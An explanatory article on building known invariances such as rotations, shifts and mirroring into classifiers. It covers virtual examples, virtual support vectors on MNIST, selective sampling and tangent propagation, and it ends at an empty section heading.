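# Learning with known invariances: virtual examples, tangent penalties and convex constraints

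## What a known invariance is, and what a classifier must do to respect it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image or "spam" to an email. In supervised learning, a program fits the rule to training examples, which are inputs with their correct labels, and the designer hopes the rule will then label new inputs correctly. The designer often knows more about the task than the examples show. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after someone tilts the paper a little, and a spam email is still spam after the sender respells a word. A known invariance is a change to the input that the designer knows, before training, should leave the correct label unchanged. *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, gives shifts of pitch and distortions of timing as changes that a speech recogniser may need to ignore.

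A learning algorithm does not start with this knowledge. Most algorithms treat an image of 16 by 16 pixels as a list of 256 brightness values. Moving a pen stroke one pixel sideways alters many of those values, and nothing in the list marks the change as harmless. Simard and colleagues grant that a system with plenty of examples and unlimited training time could learn the invariance from the data alone, but add that this is often infeasible. Researchers therefore want to build the invariance into training directly, which first requires stating it precisely.

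### Transformation sets, trajectories and tangent vectors

The transformation set contains all the changes to an input that the designer allows. *Invariant kernel functions for pattern analysis and machine learning* (Haasdonk and Burkhardt, 2007) represents it as a set T of functions from inputs to inputs that includes the identity function. Applying every member of T to an input x gives a set of transformed inputs with the same or nearly the same meaning as x. T may be finite or infinite, and its members need not form a smooth family, so it can include respellings of a word as well as rotations. A function f is strictly invariant under T if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every t in T.

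Many transformations depend on a number, such as the angle θ of a rotation. An image with 256 pixels can be treated as a point in a space with 256 axes, the input space. As θ varies, the rotated image x(θ) moves through that space along a curve, the trajectory of x. Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, treat the whole trajectory, an infinite set of points, as one training example. If the designer allows both rotation and shifting, the curve becomes a surface, and in general n parameters give a surface of at most n dimensions.

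The tangent vector is the direction in which x starts to move when the transformation acts by a tiny amount. It is t = dx(θ)/dθ at θ = 0, with x(0) = x, so x(θ) ≈ x + θt for small θ. For an image, t is a list of 256 numbers, like the image itself, and a program can approximate the tangent vector for rotation by rotating the image very slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. Some known invariances, such as mirroring an image or replacing a letter, have no tangent vector because the change cannot be made by a tiny amount. Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, point out that methods based on derivatives do not apply to such discrete symmetries.

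A tangent vector also gives the direction of a transformation but not how far the designer allows it to go, such as whether a rotation may be 5 degrees or 50. For most invariances, that limit matters a great deal.

### How far an invariance reaches, and for which labels

Teo, Globerson and colleagues observe in *Convex Learning with Invariances* that most invariances hold only locally, near the original input. An image of a 6 becomes a 9 if it is rotated too far. The same happens with text. A spam filter should treat "V1agra" and "V!agra" like "Viagra", so the designer allows small edits. But changing the V to a d and adding an m at the end gives "diagram", which should not count against an email, even though each edit alone looks like one the designer meant to allow.

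Other invariances depend on the label. In an example from Teo and colleagues, a 0 or an 8 mirrored left to right keeps its label, but a mirrored 2 is not a proper 2. We can use such an invariance in training, where the labels are known, but not to preprocess a new image, because we would need to know the digit to decide whether mirroring is safe. Teo and colleagues therefore let the set of transformations depend on the label as well as the input.

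Exact invariance is too strict for many tasks because, as Haasdonk and Burkhardt explain, a function that is exactly invariant to small rotations is invariant to all of them. If turning any image by one degree leaves the value of f unchanged, then turning it by two degrees does too, and so on up to 180. Such a function cannot tell 6 from 9, M from W, or Z from N. The designer wants the output to stay the same, or nearly so, only over a limited range around each genuine example. That range must be measured from the example and not from its copies, because otherwise two permitted rotations of 20 degrees would add up to one of 40, which the designer never approved.

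No theorem sets the limit on how far an example can be transformed without changing its label, so the designer has to judge it. For handwritten digits, Teo and colleagues rotated by 10 degrees in either direction, while Graepel and Herbrich plotted trajectories from −20 to 20 degrees. If the range is too narrow, the classifier gains little, and if it is too wide, the training data contain nines labelled as sixes. The designer can also penalize some mistakes less than others, as Teo and colleagues suggest for photographs so over-exposed that they are almost impossible to label.

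All of this assumes that the designer already knows the invariance. Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025) argue in *RECON* that real symmetries are often unknown in advance, partial, or different from one instance to the next, and they propose a method for discovering them from unlabelled data. In the work described below, a person specifies the set of transformations, which suits tasks such as digit recognition, where people understand the distortions well.

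That work repeatedly uses two collections of handwritten digits. USPS, from the US Postal Service, has 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of 16 by 16 pixels, and MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

### Support vector machines in brief

Much of the work on known invariances before 2013 used the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the largest possible margin. Label the classes +1 and −1. A linear SVM computes a score

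f(x) = w·x + b,

where the weight vector w has one entry per input coordinate, w·x is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add up), and b is a constant. The sign of the score is the predicted label, so an example with label y is on the right side when y·f(x) is positive. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more.

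The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the margin is the smallest such distance over the training examples. Doubling both w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was, so by convention w and b are scaled to give the nearest examples a score of exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. In *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, Schölkopf, Simard and colleagues state the training problem as minimising ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

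Real data seldom separate cleanly, so in practice an SVM may violate these constraints, with a penalty given by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The loss is zero when y·f(x) is at least 1 and rises by one for each unit that y·f(x) falls below 1. A correct example too close to the boundary therefore has a loss between 0 and 1, and a misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖², and the multiplier sets the trade-off between fitting the examples and keeping a wide margin.

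The solution is w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of training examples in which most of the weights αᵢ are zero. The examples with nonzero weight are the support vectors, and they lie on, inside or beyond the margin. Burges and Schölkopf note that deleting all the other training data and training again gives the same solution. Their ten MNIST classifiers, one for each digit against the rest, had between 757 and 3,053 support vectors out of 60,000 training images.

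Straight boundaries are too simple for many tasks, so SVMs use kernels to draw curved ones. Substituting the weighted sum into the score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, in which inputs appear only inside inner products. A kernel k(x, x′) replaces that inner product with the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), where Φ maps each input to a longer list of features. For inputs with two coordinates, multiplying out k(x, x′) = (x·x′)² shows that it equals the inner product of the feature lists (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and (x₁′², √2·x₁′x₂′, x₂′²), but the program only has to compute x·x′ and square it. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, the method stays linear in the feature space and never has to compute there explicitly. With these features a classifier can use a circle around the origin as its boundary, and no rotation about the origin moves a point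 across it. Training may not find that circle, however, because the same features also allow ellipses and hyperbolas, which may fit a small training set just as well.

### A point that may rotate by 20 degrees

A single point in the plane is enough to show the problem, and Chapelle and Schölkopf, in *Incorporating Invariances in Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, use a toy problem of the same sort, with points in a square and small rotations about the origin. Let x = (2, 1) have label +1, and suppose the designer knows that rotating x about the origin by up to 20 degrees in either direction does not change the label. The rotated point is

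x(θ) = (2cos θ − sin θ, 2sin θ + cos θ).

The trajectory over all angles is a circle of radius √5, and the transformation set covers a 40-degree arc of it. Differentiating the trajectory at θ = 0 gives the tangent vector t = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to x.

Now compare two linear classifiers, both with b = 0, on x and on its copies at the two ends of the arc.

| Angle | Rotated point | Score, w = (1, −1) | Hinge loss | Score, w = (2, 1) | Hinge loss |
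|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | (2.22, 0.26) | 1.97 | 0 | 4.70 | 0 |
| 0° | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| +20° | (1.54, 1.62) | −0.09 | 1.09 | 4.70 | 0 |

The classifier w = (1, −1) gets x right with the full margin of 1, so x adds nothing to the training loss. But it misclassifies the copy at +20 degrees. Its score along the arc is cos θ − 3 sin θ, which reaches zero at about 18.4 degrees, so w mislabels every permitted rotation beyond that angle, and training on x alone does not penalize these errors.

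Over the three copies in the table, the average hinge loss is 0.36 and the worst is 1.09. With copies spread evenly over the whole arc, the average falls to about 0.27, because half the arc has no loss, while the worst stays at 1.09. The average therefore depends on which copies the designer generates, whereas the worst-case loss, which Teo and colleagues use for training, depends only on the limits of the set.

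The tangent vector t gives an estimate of how a rotation changes the score. Chapelle and Schölkopf note that, for a linear classifier, a small movement dx changes the score by exactly w·dx, so the slope of the score along the rotation is w·t. For w = (1, −1), the slope is −3 per radian. Twenty degrees is 0.35 radians, so the predicted score at the end of the arc is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, close to the true −0.09. For w = (2, 1), the slope is 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0, because this weight vector is orthogonal to t.

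The classifier w = (2, 1) scores higher partly because it is longer, but it also does better on distance to the boundary, which does not depend on length. The point x lies 2.24 from its boundary and only 0.71 from the boundary of the other classifier. Even so, w = (2, 1) is not strictly invariant. Its score is 5cos θ, which falls from 5 to 4.70 at the ends of the arc and would reach zero at 90 degrees. A zero slope at x guarantees a nearly constant score only for very small rotations. The classifier succeeds over the whole arc because its score starts high and falls slowly.

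If only the label matters, the classifier's score can change under a transformation as long as its sign doesn't, so Schölkopf and colleagues call a constant score sufficient but not strictly necessary for points away from the boundary. Chapelle and Schölkopf prefer to keep the score steady as well, because distance from the boundary gives some indication of how probable the label is, and a harmless rotation should not change that probability much. The methods differ partly in whether they require a steady score or only a steady label.

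If x were the only training point and there were no constant term, a plain SVM would find the direction (2, 1), because the shortest w that gives x a score of 1 is (0.4, 0.2). In a real training set, other examples move w away from this direction, and the training method must correct for that. There are three ways to do so. The first is to add rotated copies of x to the training set with the label +1, so that the failure at +20 degrees enters the ordinary hinge loss. The second is to penalise the slope, for instance by adding a multiple of (w·t)² to the training objective, where (w·t)² is 9 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. The third is to constrain the classifier to be correct at every angle from −20 to 20 degrees.

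## Virtual examples and virtual support vectors

The most direct way to use a known invariance is to add transformed copies of the training examples to the training set. A tilted 3 goes in with the label 3, and a spam email with a respelled word goes in with the label "spam". Each copy is a virtual example, and the training program treats it like any other example. If the designer allows k transformations t₁, …, tₖ, with the identity among them, then m training examples become mk, and training minimises

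(1/m) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ loss(yᵢ, f(tⱼ(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where i runs over the original examples, j runs over the transformations, and λ sets the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping w short. The inner sum is the average loss of one example over its copies. Many copies with no loss can therefore outweigh a single copy with a large one.

The designer can also replace the equal weights 1/k with unequal ones, for instance because writers tilt their digits by 2 degrees more often than by 20. If the transformation depends on a continuous parameter θ, the inner sum approximates an integral of the loss along the trajectory, weighted by how often the designer expects each θ to occur. For very small transformations, this average is close to the loss on the originals plus a penalty on the classifier's slope along the trajectory, so training on virtual examples is then approximately the same as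 training with a tangent penalty.

Two virtual examples are enough to keep the point (2, 1) out of a linear SVM's margin when it rotates by up to 20 degrees in either direction. Adding copies at −20 and +20 degrees changes the plain SVM's w from (0.40, 0.20) to (0.43, 0.21), which is 6% longer. The two copies then score exactly 1, and every rotation between them scores more. This works because a linear classifier's score along the arc is a cosine curve. If such a curve is at least 1 at two points less than half a turn apart, it is at least 1 everywhere between them. But a kernel classifier's curved boundary can cut through the trajectory between two copies, so the copies have to be closer together.

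### Mirror images and other discrete symmetries

Burges and Schölkopf argue that virtual examples are worth the extra data because they are easy to use with any learning algorithm and work for any invariance, including discrete symmetries such as mirroring.

Mirroring can also produce information that the original image lacks. Suppose the left half of a three-dimensional object, such as a chair, mirrors its right half, and one of its points lies a distance X to the right of the symmetry plane, at height Y and depth Z. The point's twin lies at (−X, Y, Z). A distant camera that has moved around the object by an angle φ records the point at horizontal position X cos φ + Z sin φ. Mirroring the photograph changes this position to −X cos φ − Z sin φ, which is exactly where a camera at angle −φ would record the twin. Mirroring a photograph taken from 30 degrees to the right therefore gives a correct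 view from 30 degrees to the left, without a second photograph.

Poggio and Vetter (1992), in *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View*, proved that a single "non-accidental" two-dimensional view is enough to recognize any bilaterally symmetric object. A view from straight ahead is accidental because it is identical to its mirror image, so the mirror image adds no information. If an object has more symmetry, a program can also recover its three-dimensional structure from one view.

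People seem to use the same trick. In *The importance of symmetry and virtual views in three-dimensional object recognition*, Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1994) predicted that someone who has seen one view of an object will recognise new views more easily if the object is symmetric, especially if the new view is close to the mirrored one. Their psychophysical experiments supported this prediction.

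A designer who doesn't know the formula for a transformation can sometimes learn it from examples. Poggio and Vetter show that for certain families of objects, which they call linear object classes, a program can learn the exact transformation from one view to another from a small set of examples, then apply it to an object it has seen only once. Face-recognition researchers similarly used photographs of prototype faces from several sides to synthesise turned views of a person from a single picture. Niyogi et al. (1998), in *Incorporating Prior Information in Machine Learning by Creating Virtual Examples*, present prior information as the natural remedy for a training set that is too small, and say that a learner may already have this information about the domain or may learn it from prototypical examples. Learned transformations are riskier, because a mistake in the transformation adds wrong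 images to the training set, labelled as if they were correct.

For a mirror symmetry, virtual examples can make an SVM exactly invariant at every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose f minimises the objective over a training set that contains every example and its mirror image. Let g be the function that mirrors its input and then applies f.
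2. The function g has the same total loss as f, because mirroring only swaps the examples with their copies. It also has the same ‖w‖ if the kernel gives the same value when both of its inputs are mirrored. Polynomial kernels do, because mirroring rearranges the pixels in both images in the same way and leaves the inner product unchanged.
3. So g minimises the objective too. The minimising w is unique, which means that f and g are the same function and f gives every image and its mirror image the same score.

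The argument requires a set of transformations that stays the same when we combine all its members with any one of them. Mirroring twice returns the original image, so the pair "identity and mirror" qualifies. Rotations of up to 20 degrees don't, since two in a row can exceed the limit. For these, virtual examples give only approximate invariance, which is appropriate for handwritten digits. In a related case, researchers showed in the 1990s that if the function to learn has radial symmetry, adding virtual examples to a radial basis function network (a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points) gives exactly the same solution as building the symmetry into the network.

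### What the copies cost

The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of transformations combined on a grid. Five angles give five copies of each digit. Adding five sizes, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts gives 5⁴ = 625 copies, and adding five slants and five ink thicknesses gives 15,625. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that would be 937.5 million virtual examples.

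Enlarging the training set is a bigger problem for SVMs than for most methods. Training time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes at least a hundred times as long. Training also uses the kernel value of every pair of examples. MNIST has 3.6 billion such pairs, and adding only four shifted copies of each digit raises the number to 90 billion.

Burges and Schölkopf attribute the slow training to the correlations between the copies as well as to their number. A digit and its copy rotated by one degree have almost the same pixel values. The copy takes as much time to process as a digit from a new writer, but it adds far less information. Near-duplicates also make the SVM's optimization problem harder. The solution is a weighted sum of training examples, and moving weight from a digit to its near-duplicate hardly changes the classifier, so an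 optimizer may spend many steps on changes that don't matter.

These drawbacks matter little when the training set is small. Teo and colleagues trained SVMs on between 10 and 50 MNIST digits per class and used twenty transformations, including shifts of one and two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees, scaling and shearing. Even at 50 digits per class, the 500 originals and 10,000 copies are a modest problem for an SVM. The SVM trained with all the copies was significantly more accurate on the standard test set than one trained on the originals alone, although it needed more support vectors. Copies help most in this setting because 50 handwritten 4s contain little of the variation found in the 10,000 test images.

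### Copying only the support vectors

For larger training sets, the designer needs a way to leave out most of the copies. In 1996 the SVM was new and had no method for using known invariances. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, supplied one by transforming only the support vectors, which they describe as the training examples most critical for determining the classification boundary. The procedure has three steps:

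1. Train an SVM on the original examples and keep its support vectors.
2. Apply each allowed transformation to each support vector. The copies keep their labels and become the virtual support vectors.
3. Train another SVM on the virtual support vectors.

For digits, the procedure runs separately for each of the ten SVMs. On MNIST, shifting every training image by one pixel in four directions would give each SVM 240,000 virtual examples. Shifting only the support vectors gives between 3,028 (digit 1, with 757 support vectors) and 12,212 (digit 8, with 3,053).

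Burges and Schölkopf give three reasons for the shortcut. The support vectors alone determine the original solution. Those that the SVM classifies correctly lie on or inside the margin, close to the boundary, where a small shift is most likely to move a copy across it. Finally, SVMs with different kernels tend to have largely the same support vectors, which suggests that these examples are critical to the task and not just to one kernel.

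These observations make the shortcut plausible but don't prove it. Adding the copies changes the training problem, and an example that the first round discarded might have mattered in the new one. This can happen when an example lies far from the boundary but moves a long way under the transformation. Let A = (1, 0) and C = (3, 10) have the label +1, let B = (−1, 0) have the label −1, and let all three rotate about the origin by up to 20 degrees. An SVM trained on the three points has the vertical axis as its boundary and A and B as support vectors. The first round discards C, which has a score of 3. But C is more than ten units from the origin, so a counterclockwise rotation of 20 degrees moves it 3.6 units, across the boundary.

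| Training data | w (b = 0 in each case) | Score of C at 0° | Score of C at +20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (1, 0) | 3.00 | −0.60 |
| Copies of the support vectors A and B at ±20° | (1.06, 0) | 3.19 | −0.64 |
| A, B, C and their copies at ±20° | (1.12, 0.16) | 4.97 | 1.00 |

The virtual support vectors don't move the boundary, so the rotated C stays on the wrong side. Running the procedure again doesn't help, because C isn't a support vector of the new SVM either. Only training on the copies of all three points tilts the boundary enough. Shifting a digit by one pixel is a smaller change than this rotation, and it moves most digits by roughly similar distances, so the failure is probably rarer in digit recognition than the example suggests. The failure becomes more likely as the allowed transformations get larger.

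The shortcut also copies some unwanted examples. Every training example that the SVM misclassifies is a support vector, including any with the wrong label, so one mislabelled digit becomes four in the second round of training.

### Results on MNIST

Burges and Schölkopf tested the method on MNIST with the kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)⁵, whose features are products of five pixel values. Their SVM penalised the square of each margin violation instead of the violation itself. They shifted the support vectors by one pixel in each of the four directions, then retrained with the same settings on only the shifted images.

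The error on the 10,000 test images fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, which is hard to explain by chance. Nine of the ten digit classifiers also made fewer errors after the second round. The classifier for 6 had the largest percentage drop, from 30 errors to 18, while the one for 4 made 30 errors both times.

Training took twice as long in total, which was a minor drawback given the gain. Slower classification was a larger one. To classify a new image, an SVM computes its kernel value with every support vector, and more than half of the virtual support vectors became support vectors of the new SVMs. The ten original SVMs had 19,523 support vectors in total and the ten new ones had 44,444, so each new image took roughly twice as long to classify. The original SVMs were already slow, at about 14 million multiply-add operations per image.

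Burges and Schölkopf fixed this with a method that Burges had developed separately, the reduced set. The SVM's weight vector w is a weighted sum of the feature vectors Φ(s) of thousands of support vectors s. The reduced-set method looks for a much shorter sum,

w′ = Σₖ γₖ Φ(zₖ),

that lies as close to w as possible. The points zₖ don't have to be training examples. The method searches for them by conjugate gradient descent, an iterative optimization technique that follows the slope of ‖w − w′‖², which it can compute from kernel values alone. For the MNIST classifiers, the search ran over some 50,000 variables at a time and was, by the account of Burges and Schölkopf, computationally very expensive. A designer pays that cost only once, though, and every later classification is faster.

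They limited the reduced set to one fiftieth as many vectors as the virtual support vector machine had. Since w′ only approximates w, the old threshold b no longer fits well, so they estimated a new one. They had no validation set, meaning labelled examples held back from training, so they used the original training images. These were suitable because the second round of training had used only shifted copies. For the digit 1, the new threshold cut the test errors from 24 to 12.

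| Machine | Test error | Vectors in all ten classifiers | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 1.4% | 19,523 | about 14 million |
| Virtual support vector SVM | 1.0% | 44,444 | roughly twice as many |
| Reduced set of the virtual support vector SVM | 1.1% | 890 | about 650,000 |

The final machine is 22 times faster than the original and more accurate. The gap of 0.1 points between it and the full virtual support vector machine is about ten images, which chance could easily produce. The reduced set didn't preserve every classifier equally well, and for the digit 7 it made 57 errors, compared with 43 for the original SVM. The method's success is surprising because the search ended far from its target. For the first five digits, it reduced the squared distance ‖w − w′‖² by a factor of only 2.4 on average before progress became too slow to continue. Classification depends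 only on the sign of the score, and a rough copy of w evidently gets most of the signs right.

Convolutional neural networks, whose structure gives them some tolerance to shifts, were still ahead. Burges and Schölkopf list LeNet5 at 0.9% error with about 350,000 operations per image, and a boosted version of LeNet4 at 0.7% with about 450,000. They write that SVMs are "not in this league yet". By then they had reduced the error of a virtual support vector machine to 0.8% by choosing a different kernel, and they suggested adding small rotations and changes in ink thickness.

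The method became standard for SVMs. In 2001, Chapelle and Schölkopf called it the previous method of choice and reported better digit recognition from building the invariance into the kernel. By 2002, SVMs trained with known invariances had the lowest reported test error on MNIST, and they trained significantly faster than earlier SVMs.

### Choosing copies while training runs

The virtual support vector method selects examples to copy only once, after the first round of training, and then uses all the copies. Burges and Schölkopf proposed improving this by keeping only the virtual support vectors that add information about the boundary. This requires a training algorithm that can evaluate each copy as it is processed.

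Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues (2005) developed such an algorithm, LASVM, to address the question of whether all training examples should get equal attention. LASVM is an online algorithm: it processes examples one at a time and always has a working classifier, instead of solving a single large problem at the end. It converges to the ordinary SVM solution. Bordes and colleagues found that it reliably reached competitive accuracy on a range of data sets after a single pass through the training data.

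An online SVM can skip most copies, because a copy with no hinge loss would not change the current classifier. Computing a copy's score to check its loss takes one kernel evaluation per current support vector, which is much less computation than including the copy in the optimization. The program can therefore examine many copies and train on few, a method called selective sampling.

Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, combined LASVM with a selective-sampling method for invariances that Loosli and others had proposed in 2005. They trained an SVM on 8.1 million handwritten digits with a single processor and reported state-of-the-art recognition results. By comparison, each virtual support vector machine of 1996 was trained on at most 12,212 shifted images.

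The digits were made from MNIST by elastic deformation, which bends and stretches different parts of an image by different amounts, much as handwriting varies. Loosli and Bottou's program, described in *The infinite MNIST dataset* (2007), starts from a training image, the image's precomputed tangent vector and a set of pseudo-random vector fields, which are grids of small arrows that specify how far to push the ink at each point. Each example's number determines both the original digit and the deformation, so the program can regenerate the same image from its number instead of storing it. In principle, the numbering covers about a trillion distinct examples. The first 8.1 million are the 60,000 original training images and 134 deformed versions of each.

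This saves a lot of memory. At one byte per pixel, 8.1 million images of 28 by 28 pixels would fill more than 6 gigabytes, whereas the data for generating them take up about 700 megabytes. Loosli and colleagues set aside another 500 megabytes for recently generated images and 6.5 gigabytes, most of their 8-gigabyte budget, for kernel values. The full table of kernel values would have about 66 trillion entries. At four bytes each, only about one in 40,000 would fit in that space, so training on this scale was possible only because the program never needed most of them.

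Random deformations also avoid the exponential growth of a grid. A designer can add a new kind of deformation to the random mixture and still generate 134 copies per digit, whereas a grid with five settings for the new deformation would need five times as many copies. However, the same number of copies then covers a larger set of transformations more thinly, and there is no guarantee that any copy comes close to the transformation that the classifier gets wrong. The 8.1 million examples are also less varied than 8.1 million separately handwritten digits would be, because each copy is a deformation of one of the 60,000 original images. If none of those images shows an open-topped 4, gently bending the other 4s is unlikely to produce one.

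### Which objective the method optimizes

Teo and colleagues grant that the virtual support vector method leads to far fewer support vectors than training on all the copies, but they object that "it is not clear which objective it optimizes". The designer of an ordinary SVM can write down the function it minimises before training starts. The same is true of an SVM trained on every virtual example, which minimises the average loss over the copies plus the penalty on ‖w‖. The virtual support vector method trains twice, and the data for the second round depend on the support vectors found in the first. A different kernel or penalty in the first round can change those support vectors, and with them the function that the second round minimises. The final classifier minimises that function exactly, but the designer cannot write it down until the first round is finished.

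This matters in practice because the designer can't judge the final classifier by the standard that motivated the method. Two runs with different first rounds produce classifiers that minimise different functions, so the designer can compare them only by their error on held-out data. When a classifier fails on a permitted rotation, the designer also can't tell whether the procedure never generated the rotated copy or the penalty on ‖w‖ outweighed it.

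The method does have a clear objective in one case, when the second-round classifier gets every copy left out of that round correct by a margin of at least 1. The missing copies then have no loss, so adding them to the objective leaves its value unchanged for this classifier and can't lower it for any other. The classifier therefore also minimises the objective for the full set of copies, with the same penalty on each margin violation. A designer can check the condition by scoring the missing copies. It fails in the example with the points A, B and C, because the rotated C has a score of −0.64 and a hinge loss of 1.64.

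If the test fails, the designer can add the copies that violate the margin, train again and repeat until none are left. This turns the heuristic into a method with a fixed objective. Teo and colleagues do this, but their objective counts only the worst copy of each example instead of the average over all copies. Their algorithm searches for that copy during training, so the optimization itself produces the support vectors.

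## Tangent propagation: penalising the slope along a transformation

A classifier can also learn an invariance without transformed copies of the training examples. In 1991, five years before the virtual support vector method, Simard and colleagues introduced tangent propagation, or tangent prop, which trains a neural network on both its outputs and the slope of those outputs along a transformation.

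They objected that training on distorted copies makes the designer choose how large the distortions should be and how many copies to make. They also objected that, because the copies closely resemble the originals, there may be no learning rate at which the network learns the invariance reasonably fast while its training on the originals stays stable. Tangent propagation gives the invariance its own term in the training objective, so the designer can strengthen the invariance without changing anything else.

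Many curves in the plane pass through four given points, and some of them swing widely in between. If the true slope at each point is also known, requiring the fitted curve to match it leaves the curve much less room to stray. For a digit classifier, a known invariance gives the slope of the ideal score in some directions, though not all. If a small rotation should not change the score, the slope along the tangent vector for rotation should be zero.

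### Computing the tangent vector of an image

Rotating the image slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle gives the tangent vector only if the brightness changes smoothly, but pixels are discrete. For example, a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a pen stroke might have values 0, 0, 1, 1. If the program rounds each position to the nearest pixel, shifting the row by a hundredth of a pixel changes nothing, so the tangent vector is zero. Shifting it by slightly more than half a pixel changes one value by 1, and dividing by the shift gives almost 2. The result depends on the step size, so it isn't a derivative.

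Simard and colleagues therefore smooth the image first by convolving it with a Gaussian, which replaces each pixel with a bell-shaped spot of brightness. The sharp edge becomes a ramp, so a small shift changes the brightness at each position in proportion to the size of the shift. The program computes where each pixel lands after the rotation, takes the smoothed brightness there, subtracts the smoothed brightness at the pixel's original position, and divides by the rotation angle. It can compute tangent vectors as needed instead of storing them.

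Smoothing also allows a shortcut, which Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, set out for seven transformations. Let I(u, v) be the smoothed brightness at horizontal position u and vertical position v, measured from the centre of the image, and let I_u and I_v be its derivatives in the two directions. Apart from the sign, which a squared penalty ignores, the tangent vectors include:

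| Transformation | Tangent vector at position (u, v) |
|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | I_u |
| Vertical shift | I_v |
| Rotation | v·I_u − u·I_v |
| Scaling | u·I_u + v·I_v |
| Thicker or thinner strokes | √(I_u² + I_v²) |

Convolving the original image with the derivative of the Gaussian along u gives I_u, and using the derivative along v gives I_v. Pixel-by-pixel arithmetic on these two images then gives every tangent vector in the table, without rotating or scaling the image.

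Smoothing with a wider Gaussian makes the trajectory straighter, so x + θt stays accurate for larger θ, but it also blurs the digit. Simard and colleagues measured this trade-off for tangent distance, a related method that compares two images after moving each along its tangent vectors. On digits of 16 by 16 pixels, a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. More smoothing closed the lower loop of some 5s, which the program then classified as 6s, and less smoothing lost some of the invariance.

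### The objective and the algorithm

Let f(x) be the network's output, and let t₁, …, tₙ be the tangent vectors of x. The slope of f along tᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when x moves in that direction. Training minimises E + μ·Er, where E is the usual loss on the training examples and

Er = Σₓ Σᵢ (kᵢ(x) − slope of f at x along tᵢ)².

Here kᵢ(x) is the slope the designer wants, which is zero for an invariance. A network with several outputs has one such term for each output. The weight μ sets the trade-off between the two goals, and Simard and colleagues call it "tremendously important".

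The desired slope doesn't have to be zero. A network that estimates how many degrees a digit is tilted should have a slope of 1 per degree of rotation. *Noise & pattern* (2025) uses a similar target in a method for detecting defects in images. The method's network reconstructs a normal version of the input, so a small legitimate change in the input should produce the same change in the output. The training therefore penalises the distance between the Jacobian, the matrix of all the network's slopes, and the identity matrix. A target of zero would flatten the detail that the network has to reproduce.

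For the rotating point x = (2, 1), both w = (1, −1) and w = (2, 1) have zero hinge loss, but the penalty (w·t)² is 9 for the first and 0 for the second. Every w that gives x a score of exactly 1 has the form (0.4, 0.2) + s·(−1, 2) for some number s, and its penalty is 25s². Other training examples may move s away from zero, for example to s = −0.6, which gives w = (1, −1), and the penalty pushes s back towards zero. A classifier can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all of its scores, so the term only works alongside a loss that keeps the scores up.

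In a neural network, the slope depends on all the weights in a more complicated way. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum a of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant called the bias, and passes it through an activation function h, which is usually S-shaped in networks of that period. Standard training uses backpropagation, which starts with the loss at the output and works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributes to it. Tangent propagation adds a second network with the same weights, in which every activation function is replaced by multiplication by its current slope. This is the linearised copy. One training step on one example works as follows:

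1. The ordinary forward pass computes aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ and xᵢ = h(aᵢ) for each unit i, layer by layer, where xⱼ are the outputs of the previous layer.
2. The tangent forward pass starts with the tangent vector in place of the image and computes αᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼξⱼ and ξᵢ = h′(aᵢ)αᵢ. At the last layer, ξ is the slope of the network's output along the transformation.
3. The tangent backward pass starts from the error in that slope. At each unit it computes βᵢ, the derivative of the objective with respect to ξᵢ, and ψᵢ = h′(aᵢ)βᵢ, the derivative with respect to αᵢ.
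4. The ordinary backward pass computes bᵢ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ, and then yᵢ = h′(aᵢ)bᵢ + h″(aᵢ)αᵢβᵢ, the derivative with respect to aᵢ.
5. The derivative of the whole objective with respect to the weight wᵢⱼ is yᵢxⱼ + ψᵢξⱼ, and the program moves the weight a small step against it.

A network with one hidden unit shows where the term with h″ comes from. The unit has weights (1, −1), a bias of 0 and a tanh activation, and the network's output is twice the unit's value. For x = (2, 1), a is 1 and the output is 2·tanh(1) = 1.52. The tangent vector (−1, 2) gives α = −3. The slope of tanh at 1 is 0.42, so the output's slope along the rotation is 2 × 0.42 × (−3) = −2.52. Training can bring this slope closer to zero by changing the weights so that α is closer to zero. It can also raise the bias to 1, which moves a to 2, where tanh is flatter, and changes the slope to −0.42 without changing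 α. The h″ term accounts for this second possibility.

Each tangent vector requires one extra forward and one extra backward pass per example. In 1998, Simard and colleagues recommended training on one image, then on one of its tangent vectors, then on the next image with a different tangent vector. This converged faster than processing all the tangent vectors of an image together. The linearised copy is needed only during training, so the trained network classifies a new image as fast as any other network of its size. The virtual support vector method, by contrast, roughly doubled the time to classify a digit.

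### Why a few tangent vectors are enough

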